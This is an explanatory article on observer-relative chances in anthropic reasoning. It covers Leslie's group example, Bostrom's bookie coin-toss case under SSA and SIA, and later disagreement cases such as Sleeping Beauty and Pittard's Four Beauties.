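# Observer-relative chances: can rational people who share their evidence still disagree?

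## Leslie's two groups of women and the error Bostrom found in the argument

An observer-relative chance is a degree of belief about some fact that rationally differs from one person to another. Most such differences are unsurprising because the people have different evidence, as when one doctor has seen a patient's scan and another has not. The question is whether two rational people with the same evidence should ever hold different degrees of belief about the same fact. John Leslie argued in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (1997) that they sometimes should. Nick Bostrom replied in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* (2000), which became chapter 8 of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that Leslie's example rests on a fallacy.

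### The terms of the dispute

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who knows only that a fair coin has landed has a credence of 1/2 that it fell heads. Leslie and Bostrom both use "chance" to mean credence, not a physical property of the coin.

An indexical fact concerns who, where or when one is, while a non-indexical fact, such as "the coin fell heads", is the same whoever states it. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a story adapted from the philosophers David Lewis and John Perry. Two amnesiacs are lost on different floors of the Stanford library. They have learned every non-indexical fact about the world from the books there, including the fact that two amnesiacs are lost in the Stanford library. One of them then finds a map with an arrow marked "You are here" pointing to the second floor. He learns which floor he is on, although he already knew every non-indexical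 fact.

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from one's own existence and position as an observer. It has two main competing rules for how facts of this kind should affect one's other beliefs. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person reasons as if she were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in her reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats her existence as evidence that more observers exist, and so weights each possible world by the number of observers in her situation.

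*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), by the physicist Ken Olum, uses a thought experiment to show how SSA and SIA differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Before looking at her room number, a person who follows SSA gives heads a probability of 50%. A person who follows SIA gives tails 99%, because tails produces a hundred times as many people. If each then finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms, the SSA follower raises her probability of heads to 99% and the SIA follower raises hers to 50%.

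Conclusions drawn from SSA can depend heavily on the reference class, which is the set of observers from which a person regards herself as drawn. Olum changes the example so that tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. A human in room 7 who follows SSA should be nearly certain of heads if her reference class includes chimpanzees, and should stay at 50% if it does not.

Leslie came to observer-relative chances through the Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and Leslie did most to develop. About 60 billion humans have been born so far. A person picked at random from all humans who will ever live is far more likely to be among the first 60 billion if the final total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. In an example from Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, this reasoning raises a 5% credence in the smaller total to about 98%.

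Carter's argument depends on SSA, and Olum shows that SIA exactly cancels the shift it produces. Leslie presented his result about observer-relative chances as a way to reject "an intriguing new objection" to Carter's argument. He considered it the most interesting objection the argument had yet faced, but in his abstract he names neither the objection nor its author.

Leslie's opponents could have turned the defence against him. In a draft of *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, Bostrom (1999) noted that a reader less attached to the Doomsday argument might take Leslie's result as a reductio of SSA. Such a reader would reject SSA because it forces people with the same evidence to disagree, and would reject the Doomsday argument along with it. Bostrom therefore saw his refutation of Leslie's example as some indirect support for the Doomsday argument, although he says in the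 book that he thinks the argument ultimately fails.

### Ninety-five women and five

Leslie starts with one hundred women and splits them at random into a group of ninety-five and a group of five. A fair coin then determines which group is called "the Heads group" and which "the Tails group". The women and an external observer know all this, but nobody knows which women are in which group.

The outsider's only evidence is the coin, so he gives a 50% probability to the Heads group being the larger. A woman in the experiment knows that 95 of the 100 women are in the larger group, and she has no reason to think she is one of the other five, so she gives a 95% probability to her own group being the larger. Leslie holds that she should do so whether or not anyone has told her the group's name. She can also work out that the outsider gives 50% to her group, whichever it is, because he gives 50%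 to each. So she must apparently say that her evidence supports a 95% probability that her group is the larger, while his evidence supports a 50% probability for the same group.

Leslie called this "somewhat disconcerting" and denied that it came from some people knowing truths that others don't. But he still recommended accepting it: "Any air of paradox must not prevent us from accepting these things."

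### The substitution at step three

To find the mistake, Bostrom picks a woman in the larger group, names her Liz, and lays the reasoning out in five steps:

1. Liz's credence that the group Liz is in is the larger group is 95%.
2. The group Liz is in is the Heads group.
3. Therefore Liz's credence that the Heads group is the larger group is 95%.
4. The outsider's credence that the Heads group is the larger group is 50%.
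5. Therefore chances are observer-relative.

The error is in step 3. Liz's group is the Heads group, but she does not know that. If she is asked about "the Heads group", she has the same evidence as the outsider, the coin toss, so she should answer 50%.

Bostrom traces the error to the distinction between sense and reference, which the logician Gottlob Frege made famous. "Hesperus" was a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. The two names refer to one object but present it in different ways, so a person can rationally doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. In most sentences, replacing one name with another for the same thing keeps a true sentence true. For example, if Liz's group is the Heads group and has ninety-five members, then the Heads group has ninety-five members. But the same replacement can make a true report of someone's belief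 false, because a belief about an object depends on how the believer identifies it.

Instead of stating step 3 explicitly, Leslie wrote that the woman can appreciate that the outsider puts "its" chance of being the larger at fifty per cent, where "it" is her group. This is true in one sense, since whichever group is hers, the outsider gives 50% to it under the name the coin gave it. But two people disagree only if they give different credences to the same proposition, and here there are two propositions. Both people give 50% to "the Heads group is the larger", and both give 95% to "Liz's group is the larger" if the outsider thinks of Liz simply as one of the hundred women, with no special reason for having noticed her.

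### Attempts to repair the example

The obvious remedy is to tell people more, so that Liz's 95% really does attach to the Heads group. Bostrom tries several versions, and the credences in "the Heads group is the larger" come out like this:

| What each person knows | Liz | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows which group Liz is in | 50% | 50% |
| Only Liz knows that she is in the Heads group | 95% | 50% |
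| Both know it; he drew her from all hundred women | 95% | 95% |
| Both know it; he drew her from the larger group, and she is unaware of that | 95% | 100% |
| Both know it, and both know that he drew her from the larger group | 100% | 100% |

When only Liz knows her group's name, step 3 becomes true and step 5 no longer follows. She then has information that the outsider lacks, the ordinary kind of difference that Leslie had set aside.

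Suppose the outsider also learns that Liz is in the Heads group. Whether they agree now depends on the probability each assigns to the Heads group being the larger, given that Liz is in it. If the Heads group is the larger, Liz had a 95% chance of landing in it, and if it is the smaller, a 5% chance. The coin made the two possibilities equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, Liz's credence that the Heads group is the larger is therefore (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 95%.

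The outsider cannot do the same calculation until he knows how Liz came to his attention. If he drew her at random from all hundred women, he uses the same figures as she does and gets the same answer. If he drew her from the larger group, then learning that she is in the Heads group makes him certain that the Heads group is larger, while Liz, who doesn't know how she was chosen, stays at 95%. This disagreement does not support Leslie, because although both know which group Liz is in, only the outsider knows that he drew her from the larger one. Once he tells her, she is certain as well.

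People can easily underrate the importance of how someone was picked, because "Liz is in the Heads group" seems to be the same evidence whoever has it. Bostrom explains that a report about another person reaches its hearer by some route, which can favour some reports over others. The right conclusion from "Mr. Ping observes a red room" therefore depends on why the report was about Mr. Ping and not Mr. Pong, who is in a green room. The question of why the report was about one person and not another doesn't arise for "I observe a red room".

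An earlier paper, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996), shows with an example how large the effect can be. Three buildings hold a hundred people each, one to a floor, and a fourth holds three people, one on each of its lowest three floors. An outsider picks a name at random from the list of all 303 people and finds that this person is on the second floor. The person has a 75% probability of being in a full building, because three of the four people on second floors are in full buildings. If the outsider instead picks a building at random, then a name at random from that building's list, and again finds the person on the second floor, the probability is 8%.

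### Betting against Mr. L

Someone might still insist that an insider and an outsider should give different odds on the Heads group for some reason other than a difference in what they know. Bostrom answers this in a footnote about an imaginary philosopher, Mr. L, and says he hopes Leslie himself would not hold this view.

At a philosophy conference, experimenters divide a hundred philosophers into two groups and name the groups by a coin toss, as in Leslie's case. Mr. L watches from outside and states his credence, p, that the Heads group is larger. The experimenters then repeat the experiment with Mr. L among the hundred, without telling him which group he is in, and he states a second credence, p′. If either credence differs from 50%, the experimenters can make money from him by repeating that version of the experiment and betting at odds halfway between his credence and 50%.

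Suppose that as an insider he says 95%. Halfway between that and 50% is 72.5%, so he will spend 72.5 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if the Heads group is larger. The ticket pays half the time, so he loses an average of 22.5 cents a round.

The argument works against Mr. L, but his position differs slightly from the one Leslie stated. The woman in Leslie's case gives 95% to "my group is the larger". Mr. L could pay 95 cents a round for a ticket on that proposition and break even, since he would be in the larger group in 95 rounds out of a hundred. An outsider who sold him such tickets for 50 cents, on the ground that each group has an even chance of being the larger, would lose an average of 45 cents on each. The bets therefore support Bostrom's diagnosis, since the right price is 50 cents for a ticket on a group identified by its coin-given name and 95 cents for a ticket on the group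 that contains a given participant.

### When the two sides meet

If Bostrom's diagnosis is right, an insider and an outsider will agree once they are talking about the same group and both know how they came to be talking. Two further variants test this. They are illustrations, and neither comes from Leslie or Bostrom.

In one case, the outsider picks one of the two groups at random, without knowing its size, and a randomly chosen member of that group answers him. Both of them know the procedure. He is 50% confident that the group he has reached is the larger one. She began the day 95% confident that her own group, the one he has reached, was the larger, so the clash that Leslie described seems to have come back.

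But she has learned that she is the one who answered. The outsider was equally likely to pick either group, and each woman in the chosen group then had one chance in 95 of being the one to answer if it was the larger group, or one in five if it was the smaller. Dividing her 95% credence in the larger group by 95 gives 0.01, and dividing her 5% credence in the smaller group by 5 gives the same. Her credence that she is in the larger group therefore falls to 50%, and she agrees with the outsider. The 99 women who did not answer, if they know that somebody else did, raise their credence slightly, to about 95.5%.

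The second variant uses the version of the paradox in Leslie's abstract, in which each observer has strong grounds for thinking her own group is the large one but recognises that everyone in the other group has equally strong grounds for thinking the same of theirs. Suppose Ann and Beth are two of the hundred women, picked without regard to their groups, and then learn that they are in different ones. Ann was initially 95% confident that her group was the larger one. If it is, the probability that Beth is in the other group is 5/99; if Ann's group is the smaller one, the probability is 95/99. The products 0.95 × 5/99 and 0.05 × 95/99 are equal, so Ann's confidence drops to 50%, and Beth's does too by the same reasoning.

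The probabilities change if someone draws Ann from the whole hundred and then draws Beth from whichever group Ann is not in. Both groups have members, so Ann learns nothing from Beth's existence and remains 95% confident that her own group is the larger one. Beth has to allow for the way she was chosen, which lowers her confidence that her own group is larger to 5%, so the two women again agree.

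In all these versions the coin only assigns names. The same hundred women exist however it lands, so SSA and SIA both give each of them 95%, and the choice between the two rules doesn't affect the dispute over Leslie's case. Bostrom's replacement example differs because the coin decides how many people come into existence.

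## Bostrom's coin toss with a bookie, and why no bet follows

Bostrom replaces Leslie's example with one that begins in an empty world. An automaton tosses a fair coin and creates "the group", which has ten people if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails. Another person, the bookie, comes into existence however the coin lands. Everyone knows the procedure and whether she is the bookie or a member of the group. Nobody can count the others, since the count would reveal how the coin landed.

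### Two answers about one coin

Because the coin is fair, it seems that everyone should give heads 50%. Bostrom objects that this ignores what each person learns from her own role. Under SSA, the bookie regards herself as a random draw from all the people who exist. If the coin fell heads there are eleven people, so she had a 1/11 probability of being the bookie. If it fell tails there are two, so the probability was 1/2. Bayes' theorem then gives:

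P(heads | I am the bookie) = (1/11 × 1/2) / (1/11 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/13, or about 15%.

A member of the group does the same sum with 10/11 in place of 1/11, because ten of the eleven people are in the group if the coin fell heads:

P(heads | I am in the group) = (10/11 × 1/2) / (10/11 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 20/31, or about 65%.

Someone who did not yet know her role would give heads 50%. Learning the role moves her up or down from there.

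Bostrom argues against simply staying at 50% with an example from an earlier chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002). A machine creates one man with a black beard if a coin falls tails, and two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, if it falls heads. The men wake in the dark. A man who discovers that his beard is white can be certain of heads. Since a white beard would raise his credence in heads, a black beard must lower it somewhat. The bookie is in a similar position to the man with the black beard, because she would have existed either way but makes up a smaller share of the population if the coin fell heads.

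### A difference in indexical evidence

The bookie and the group members are rationally required to disagree about a coin toss, which Bostrom calls interesting but not paradoxical. Their evidence is only "the same up to indexical facts", since the bookie knows "I am the bookie" and a member knows "I am in the group". Bostrom sees nothing strange in an indexical fact bearing on a non-indexical one, because anyone who knows "I have blue eyes" can infer that somebody has blue eyes.

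The comparison with blue eyes is weaker than it looks, because a blue-eyed person can let others know that somebody has blue eyes, while everyone in the coin case already knows that there is a bookie. Bostrom says that the disagreement would disappear if everyone had the same information, but he doesn't say how to change the example to achieve this. Removing information works, since people who don't know their roles all give heads 50%. Adding it is harder, because a group member can't come to know "I am the bookie", which is false of her.

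*Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) agrees with Bostrom that observers who differ only in indexical information should have different expectations about the same experiment. But it says that observers can share such information, for example when an astronomer singles out a friend from a crowd and talks to her. Bostrom comes closest to such a meeting when he discusses one-to-one bets between a bookie and a group member.

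### Brains and an urn

Bostrom also considers the worry that his example gives observers' minds a mysterious quality that objective facts cannot capture. He responds by retelling it in physical terms. The toss now produces ten brains on heads or one on tails, and there is one other brain, labelled "the bookie". A brain called Alpha remembers having recently been in a series of states, A1 to An. At first Alpha gives heads 50%. Alpha then learns that the brain that went through those states is labelled "the bookie". A given brain is more likely to have that label if it is one of two than if it is one of eleven, so Alpha's credence in heads falls to 2/13. A second brain, Beta, learns that the brain with Beta's remembered states is one of those produced by the toss, and arrives at a credence in heads of 20/31.

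The case still has an indexical element, since Alpha recognises the states as its own. Bostrom removes this in a further version, where Alpha does not know its own label. Someone puts one ball for each existing brain into an urn and draws one at random. The ball corresponds to a brain called Gamma, and Gamma is the bookie. Alpha's credence in heads again becomes 2/13. Beta hears that another random draw picked out a member of the group, and again arrives at 20/31. Bostrom compares Alpha and Beta to any two people who estimate a probability differently because they know different things.

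In the urn version they could also settle the matter by talking. Suppose that the two draws were independent, each from a full urn, and that Alpha and Beta tell each other the results. The probability of one draw finding the bookie and the other finding a group member is 1/11 × 10/11 if the coin fell heads, and 1/2 × 1/2 if it fell tails. Both brains should therefore give heads 40/161, or about 25%. (This sum is an illustration and not Bostrom's.)

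The urn supplies a physical process that makes Gamma a random sample. In the earlier version, nothing selected Alpha, who reasons as though something had. Bostrom was blunter about this in his 1999 draft than in the book. He asked how there can be a random sample without a physical procedure for selecting one, what class the sample comes from, and whether that class includes future people whose existence the laws of physics have not yet settled. In both places he answers that these are difficulties for SSA itself and that the example only restates them, so it gives no new grounds for suspicion. That is fair, but it also means that the retelling gives a reader who already doubted SSA no reason to accept it.

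Elsewhere in *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom defends using SSA without a random mechanism. In his example, a hundred prisoners occupy a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that her cell is blue, even if nobody assigned the cells at random and the prisoners have been there since the beginning of the universe. On this view, SSA only specifies certain conditional probabilities and does not require a "time-travelling stochastic stork" to deliver people into the world.

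*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) takes a similar line. On its minimal reading of the sampling metaphor, a person who sets aside the contents of her memories knows only that they are one of the sets the universe produces. *Against Self-Location* (2024), by contrast, argues that credences purely about one's own location are not objective enough to support the scientific conclusions people draw from them. If that is right, the bookie is not rationally required to use 1/11, and her 2/13 is only one of the answers open to her.

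### The bet that looks good to both sides

When one person gives heads 65% and another gives it 15%, there should be a price at which both are happy to bet. Suppose a group member pays the bookie 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin fell heads. The ticket is worth about 65 cents to the member and about 15 cents to the bookie, so each expects to gain about 25 cents. Bostrom thinks a bet like this would not necessarily count against SSA, because the bettors have different information. But he would find it peculiar if rational people started betting against one another purely because they applied SSA.

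But the bookie's calculation is wrong if she is offering the ticket to the whole group. If the coin fell tails, she sells one ticket and keeps 40 cents. If it fell heads, she sells ten, takes in $4 and pays out $10. Her expected result is (11/13 × $0.40) − (2/13 × $6), a loss of about 58 cents. To break even she would have to charge 20/31 of a dollar, or about 65 cents, which is exactly the most a member is willing to pay.

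### Any number of bookies and bystanders

Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, his doctoral dissertation, proves this for a wider range of cases. He uses four numbers:

- h is the number of people in the group if the coin falls heads.
- t is the number in the group if it falls tails.
- b is the number of bookies.
- u is the number of outsiders, who exist either way and take no part.

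Writing H for heads, G for "I am in the group" and B for "I am a bookie", he derives:

P(H|G) = h(t+b+u) / [h(t+b+u) + t(h+b+u)]

P(H|B) = (t+b+u) / (h+t+2b+2u)

With h = 10, t = 1, b = 1 and u = 0, these give the 20/31 and 2/13 of the original example.

In the first kind of bet, each bookie bets against the whole group. Bostrom describes it from the side of a member who backs tails. She pays x dollars to each bookie if the coin fell heads and receives one dollar from each if it fell tails. The most she will pay satisfies P(H|G) × x = P(not H|G). A bookie on the other side wants at least y dollars from every member if the coin fell heads, in return for paying every member a dollar if it fell tails. She has h members to collect from in one case and t members to pay in the other, so her break-even point satisfies P(H|B) × y × h = P(not H|B) × t. (The dissertation has P(H|G) in the bookie's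 equation, apparently a slip, and the book corrects it.) The two solutions are equal:

x = y = t(h+b+u) / [h(t+b+u)]

In the original example this is 0.55. Betting 55 cents against a dollar is the same as trading the heads ticket at 65 cents, since 1/1.55 is 20/31. At that price neither side expects to gain, and at any other price one side refuses.

A member and the bookie always break even on the same betting terms, even though they assign different odds to heads. The member's odds on heads are 20 to 11 and the bookie's are 2 to 11, so the member's are ten times as high. But the bookie also has ten times as many bets to settle if the coin fell heads as if it fell tails. In general, if there are h bets to settle after heads and t after tails, both ratios are h/t, so they cancel.

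In the second kind of bet, one bookie faces one member. Bostrom assumes that every bookie gets to bet and that no member bets against more than one bookie, so the number of members selected, s, is at most t, the size of the smaller group. With one bookie, if the coin fell tails, the only member is certain to be selected. If it fell heads, each of the ten members has one chance in ten. A member who learns that she has been selected must therefore divide her odds on heads by ten, from 20 to 11 down to 2 to 11. Her credence in heads is now 2/13, the same as the bookie's, and neither has any reason to bet. A member who learns that someone else has been selected can be certain of heads but has nobody to bet against.

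Outsiders change the size of both credences without bringing them together. Bostrom gives the percentages below, and the last column follows from his formula.

| Outsiders | Group member's credence in heads | Bookie's credence in heads | Break-even x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 15% | $0.55 |
| 10 | 85% | 36% | $0.18 |
| Number grows without limit | 91% | 50% | $0.10 |

When there are very many outsiders, the toss hardly affects the total population. The bookie makes up almost the same share of it either way, so she learns almost nothing from her role. The group's share is still about ten times larger if the coin fell heads. Bostrom had made the same point in 1996 with a world of a thousand people, to which a coin toss adds ten more on heads or one more on tails. Anyone who learns that the toss created her should consider heads about ten times as likely as tails. If there were no outsiders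 and no bookie, she would learn nothing about the coin from this and should still give heads a 50% chance.

The bookie's view of a nearby coin depends on the number of uninvolved people, who could be in distant galaxies. This may seem odd, but Bostrom accepts this kind of dependence in *Anthropic Bias* because distant people affect only what it is rational to believe about the coin, without physically influencing it.

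The no-betting result requires that the bettors care only about their own expected winnings and that, in the first kind of bet, every member takes part and the bookie knows it. Most importantly, everyone must use a single reference class that includes bookies, group members and outsiders.

A variation that is not in Bostrom shows how much depends on the reference class. Suppose there are no outsiders, group members regard themselves as drawn only from the group, and the bookie regards herself as drawn only from bookies. Then nobody learns anything about the coin from her role, so everyone gives heads a 50% chance. The bookie offers to buy a heads ticket from every member for 70 cents. Each member values the ticket at 50 cents, so she expects to gain 20 cents by selling it. The bookie has an even chance of gaining $3 or losing 70 cents, so she expects to gain $1.15. Unlike Bostrom's bookie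 and group members, who disagree about the coin but don't bet, these people would bet against each other even though they agree about it.

### The same case under SIA

Bostrom rejects SIA and does not apply it to the bookie case. SIA weights each outcome by the number of people in one's own situation. There is one bookie whether the coin fell heads or tails, so under SIA the bookie gives heads a probability of 1/2. There are ten group members if it fell heads and one if it fell tails, so a member gives heads 10/11, or about 91%.

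SIA therefore also makes chances observer-relative in Bostrom's harmless sense. It gives the two answers that his SSA formulas approach as the number of outsiders grows, but it gives them for any number of outsiders. The bets fail for the same reason as before. The member's odds on heads are 10 to 1 and the bookie's are 1 to 1, again a factor of ten, and the break-even x is 10 cents for both. In a one-to-one bet, a member who learns that she has been selected lowers her credence in heads from 10/11 to 1/2 and agrees with the bookie.

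Under SSA, the selected member and the bookie both give heads a probability of 2/13. Under SIA, both give it 1/2, the physical probability of the coin. Bostrom objects to SIA because people who don't yet know their role must give heads 11/13, simply because more people exist if the coin fell heads. In *Anthropic Bias* he imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists not to bother testing two cosmological theories, because the one with a trillion times as many observers is about a trillion times as likely to be true.

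SSA can be just as extreme when people do know their role. If heads created a million people instead of ten, a bookie who follows SSA would give heads a probability of about two in a million, while one who follows SIA would stay at 50%. In a similar case in Bostrom's next chapter, Adam and Eve know that they are the first two humans and that they will have billions of descendants if Eve conceives, so under SSA they should conclude that she almost certainly won't. He argues that some of the strange consequences of such cases are only apparent, but because of the rest he gives up the reference class of all observers, on which the figures of 2/13 and 20/31 depend.

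### What Bostrom inferred

In the *Erkenntnis* article, Bostrom claims the indirect support for the Doomsday argument. In his June 2000 dissertation, and again in the book, he claims it for SSA instead. Either way the support is modest, since he only removed a threat to SSA.

The no-betting results give no reason to prefer SSA to SIA, because the same bets fail under both. SIA cancels the Doomsday argument, so the results support that argument only if there are other reasons to prefer SSA.

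## Cases in which talking does not end the disagreement

Bostrom's bookie and group member stop disagreeing once they meet for a one-to-one bet. His critics looked for cases in which two people meet, tell each other everything they know, and still give different answers.

### Palonen's objection

Palonen (2009), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, imagines two observers who exchange information until they differ only in that one knows he is A talking to B and the other knows he is B talking to A. Palonen objects that under SSA they still arrive at different probabilities. If they gamble, they cannot both win. Each can also calculate the probability the other would use, and so ends up with two contradictory answers. Palonen asks which probability an outsider should use, and why the two observers shouldn't use that one too.

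These objections are weak against Bostrom's own example. The two sides of a bet can never both win, even when they disagree only because one has seen more than the other. The bookie can calculate the group member's 20/31, but that is the credence she would have if she were in the group, and it doesn't contradict her own 2/13. The outsiders' answer is also settled, since a bystander who exists however the coin lands and belongs to the same reference class gets the same figure as the bookie. With ten bystanders, that figure is 36% for both.

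Palonen also says that SSA conflicts with a starting assumption of some derivations of probability theory, because it lets a probability depend on who is reasoning. To support this objection, he needs a case in which two people have met and differ only in whom "I" refers to.

### Grace's two kinds of people

Katja Grace describes such a meeting in a blog post, *Agreement on anthropics*. There are two equally likely worlds. World 1 contains four A people and four B people, standing in pairs. World 2 also contains four A people but only one B person, so three of the A people meet nobody. Everyone knows her own type and regards herself as drawn only from people of that type. An A and a B who stand together tell each other what they know.

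Under SSA, the A person was certain to meet a B in World 1 and had one chance in four in World 2. After meeting one, she favours World 1 by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The B person was going to meet an A in either world, so she learns nothing from the meeting about which world she is in and stays at 50%. She also expected her partner to be fairly sure of World 1. Grace compares them to a newly married couple in a town with too few women. The husband infers from his marriage that the shortage is smaller than he thought, while his wife expected any husband of hers to think so and doesn't change her mind. Neither needs to think that the other has reasoned badly or chosen the wrong reference class.

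Although talking creates a disagreement between the A and the B under SSA, it ends one under SIA. Before they meet, the A gives World 1 a probability of 50% and the B gives it 80%. When they talk, both count the A-B pairs, four in World 1 and one in World 2, and arrive at 80%.

Grace's example drops the assumption in Bostrom's proof that everyone uses a single reference class. If all the A and B people belonged to one class, it would have eight members in World 1 and five in World 2. An A who met a B would compare 4/8 with 1/5, and so would the B, and both would give World 1 5/7, or about 71%. With separate classes they agree to bet. The A can buy a ticket from the B for 65 cents that pays a dollar in World 1, and each expects to gain 15 cents. Each of them makes only one bet, so no difference in the number of bets cancels the gap in their credences. (The figures in this paragraph are illustrations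 and not Grace's.)

Bostrom's theory allows the example. In chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*, he applies SSA to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, and lets different observer-moments use different reference classes. He rules out some classes as too wide or too narrow, but he does not require an A and a B to use the same one.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known case of this kind is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which involves only one person. The philosopher Adam Elga posed it in its usual form in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes, not knowing which day it is.

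Halfers answer 1/2, because Sleeping Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin since. Thirders answer 1/3. Elga argues for this answer by considering what Beauty should think if she learned more. If she learned that it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally likely, since the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she learned that the coin fell tails, Monday and Tuesday would be equally likely. Her three possible awakenings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails) must then be equally likely.

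SSA and SIA can be applied here by treating each awakening as an observer. SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 if the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings in the experiment. SIA gives 1/3, because tails produces twice as many awakenings.

### Pittard's Four Beauties

John Pittard, a halfer, adds a conversation to the problem in *When Beauties Disagree*, a chapter of *Oxford Studies in Epistemology* (2015). Four women, A, B, C and D, go to sleep, and the experimenters pick one of them at random to be "the Waker". Three times in the night they wake two of the women together, let them talk, and send them back to sleep with a drug that erases their memory of waking. The Waker wakes all three times, each time with a different woman, so the others wake only once each. Suppose A wakes and sees B. One of them must be the Waker. How confident should A be that she is?

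Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, derives both answers. A halfer knew that she would wake at least once, so waking leaves her with a credence of 1/4 that she is the Waker. If she is, this could equally be any of her three awakenings, and the probability that her partner is B is 1/3. If B is the Waker, A wakes only once and her partner is certain to be B. Bayes' theorem gives:

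P(A is the Waker | A's partner is B) = (1/4 × 1/3) / (1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1) = 1/4

A is therefore 75% confident that B is the Waker. B reasons in the same way and is 75% confident that A is. They have told each other all they know, and further talk would be pointless. Caie starts from this position in *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*.

A thirder counts awakenings. A has one awakening with B whether the Waker is A or B. The two possibilities were equally likely at the start, so A gives each a probability of 1/2, and B agrees.

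SSA doesn't imply the halfer's answer. Whoever the Waker is, the night contains six awakenings, three for her and one for each of the other women. If all four women regard themselves as drawn from those six, the probability of being A in the company of B is 1/6 if A is the Waker and 1/6 if B is. Both women then say 1/2. (This illustrative calculation is not from Pittard or Barlow.) The women disagree when each regards herself as drawn only from her own awakenings, which gives A and B separate reference classes, as in Grace's example.

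### The Halfer Rule and its cost

A halfer can also avoid the disagreement by adopting the Halfer Rule, under which evidence about one's own position can eliminate possible worlds but can't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. When A wakes with B, she eliminates the worlds in which C or D is the Waker. The other two were equally likely, so she gives each a probability of 1/2.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, describes a different case in which this rule goes wrong. Experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, again erasing her memory in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which day it is. Suppose she sees heads. This should give her no evidence about whether the two coins match, so her credence that they do should stay at 1/2. But under the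 Halfer Rule, she eliminates only the world with two tails. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence falls to 1/3. Seeing tails would also lower it to 1/3, so she knows on Sunday that her credence will fall whatever she sees.

A halfer who treats her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings avoids this result. She is twice as likely to see heads in a world with two heads as in a world with one, so her credence stays at 1/2. But the same procedure gives A her credence of 1/4 in Four Beauties. A halfer who rejects the Halfer Rule for Conitzer's reason and adopts this procedure instead has to accept that A and B will disagree.

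### The perspectivalist defence

Conitzer reports that Pittard argues the case of A and B may be a "robustly perspectival context", in which two people should end up with different beliefs although they have the same evidence and can communicate without restriction. Winkler (2017), in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, defines perspectivalism as the view that two people can rationally disagree even though each gives the other's argument the same weight as her own. Pittard adds "robust" because A and B have identical arguments, not just equally good ones.

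Conitzer says that Pittard bases these credences on a selection procedure much like the random draw just described. A treats the present meeting as a draw from her own awakenings, and the draw produced B. B treats it as a draw from B's own awakenings, and that draw produced A. Each can follow the other's calculation, and would make it in the other's place, without having to accept its result.

The defence is consistent, but it creates more disagreements. Suppose a visitor picks one of the night's three meetings at random, walks in, and finds A and B. The visitor was equally likely to find them whether A or B was the Waker, and so gives each a probability of 1/2. The visit gives the two halfers no new evidence, because each of their awakenings had the same one-in-three chance of being visited. The three people therefore give different probabilities that A is the Waker, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and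 no fact that any of them could share would change the others' minds.

### The friend and the clone

*Sleeping Beauty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, defends a similar disagreement between a participant in an experiment and a friend outside it. After the participant falls asleep, an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the experimenter clones the participant, memories included, and puts the clone in an identical room. In the morning the friend picks one of the two rooms at random and finds the participant there.

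The friend knows that the room had a 50% chance of being occupied after heads and was certain to be occupied after tails, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. If the participant is a halfer, his credence in heads is 1/2 on waking. He had an even chance of seeing the friend whichever way the coin fell, so her arrival does not change his credence. Each accepts that the other has made no mistake.

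According to the post, they disagree because they are answering different questions. The friend has learned that somebody is in the room she chose, while the participant has learned that *he* is in it. He can't share this with her, because saying "It's me" doesn't distinguish him from a clone.

The disagreement remains even if the friend can distinguish the participant from everyone else. Suppose everyone who wakes in a room finds a different random code on the wall, and the participant reads his out. The friend can now refer to him specifically. But someone with that code was still twice as likely to turn up in her chosen room after tails as after heads, so her credence in heads stays at 1/3. Uncertainty about which person he means therefore doesn't explain why her credence isn't 1/2.

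*Sleeping Beauty* also argues from frequencies. If the friend repeats the experiment with new participants, about a third of her meetings follow heads. The participant repeats it by going back to sleep and undergoing another toss and possible cloning. According to the post, he would find over many rounds that half of all the tosses landed heads, and that half of the tosses that led to a meeting with his friend did too.

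That is true of one line of people picked out without regard to the coin, such as whoever has the original body, but not of most of the people who would be counting. Suppose everyone who wakes after the first round goes through a second, each with a separate toss. For every person who then remembers two heads, there are on average two who remember heads and then tails, two who remember tails and then heads, and four who remember two tails. These nine people remember eighteen tosses, six of which were heads, so the average share of heads is a third. Further rounds don't change it.

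The post can't reply that "I" refers to the person with the original body, because it denies that a participant has any probability of being the original or the clone. Its figure of 1/2 comes from following a single self through every cloning and not counting the other copy. Thirders reject that way of counting, so the frequencies give them no independent reason to change their minds.

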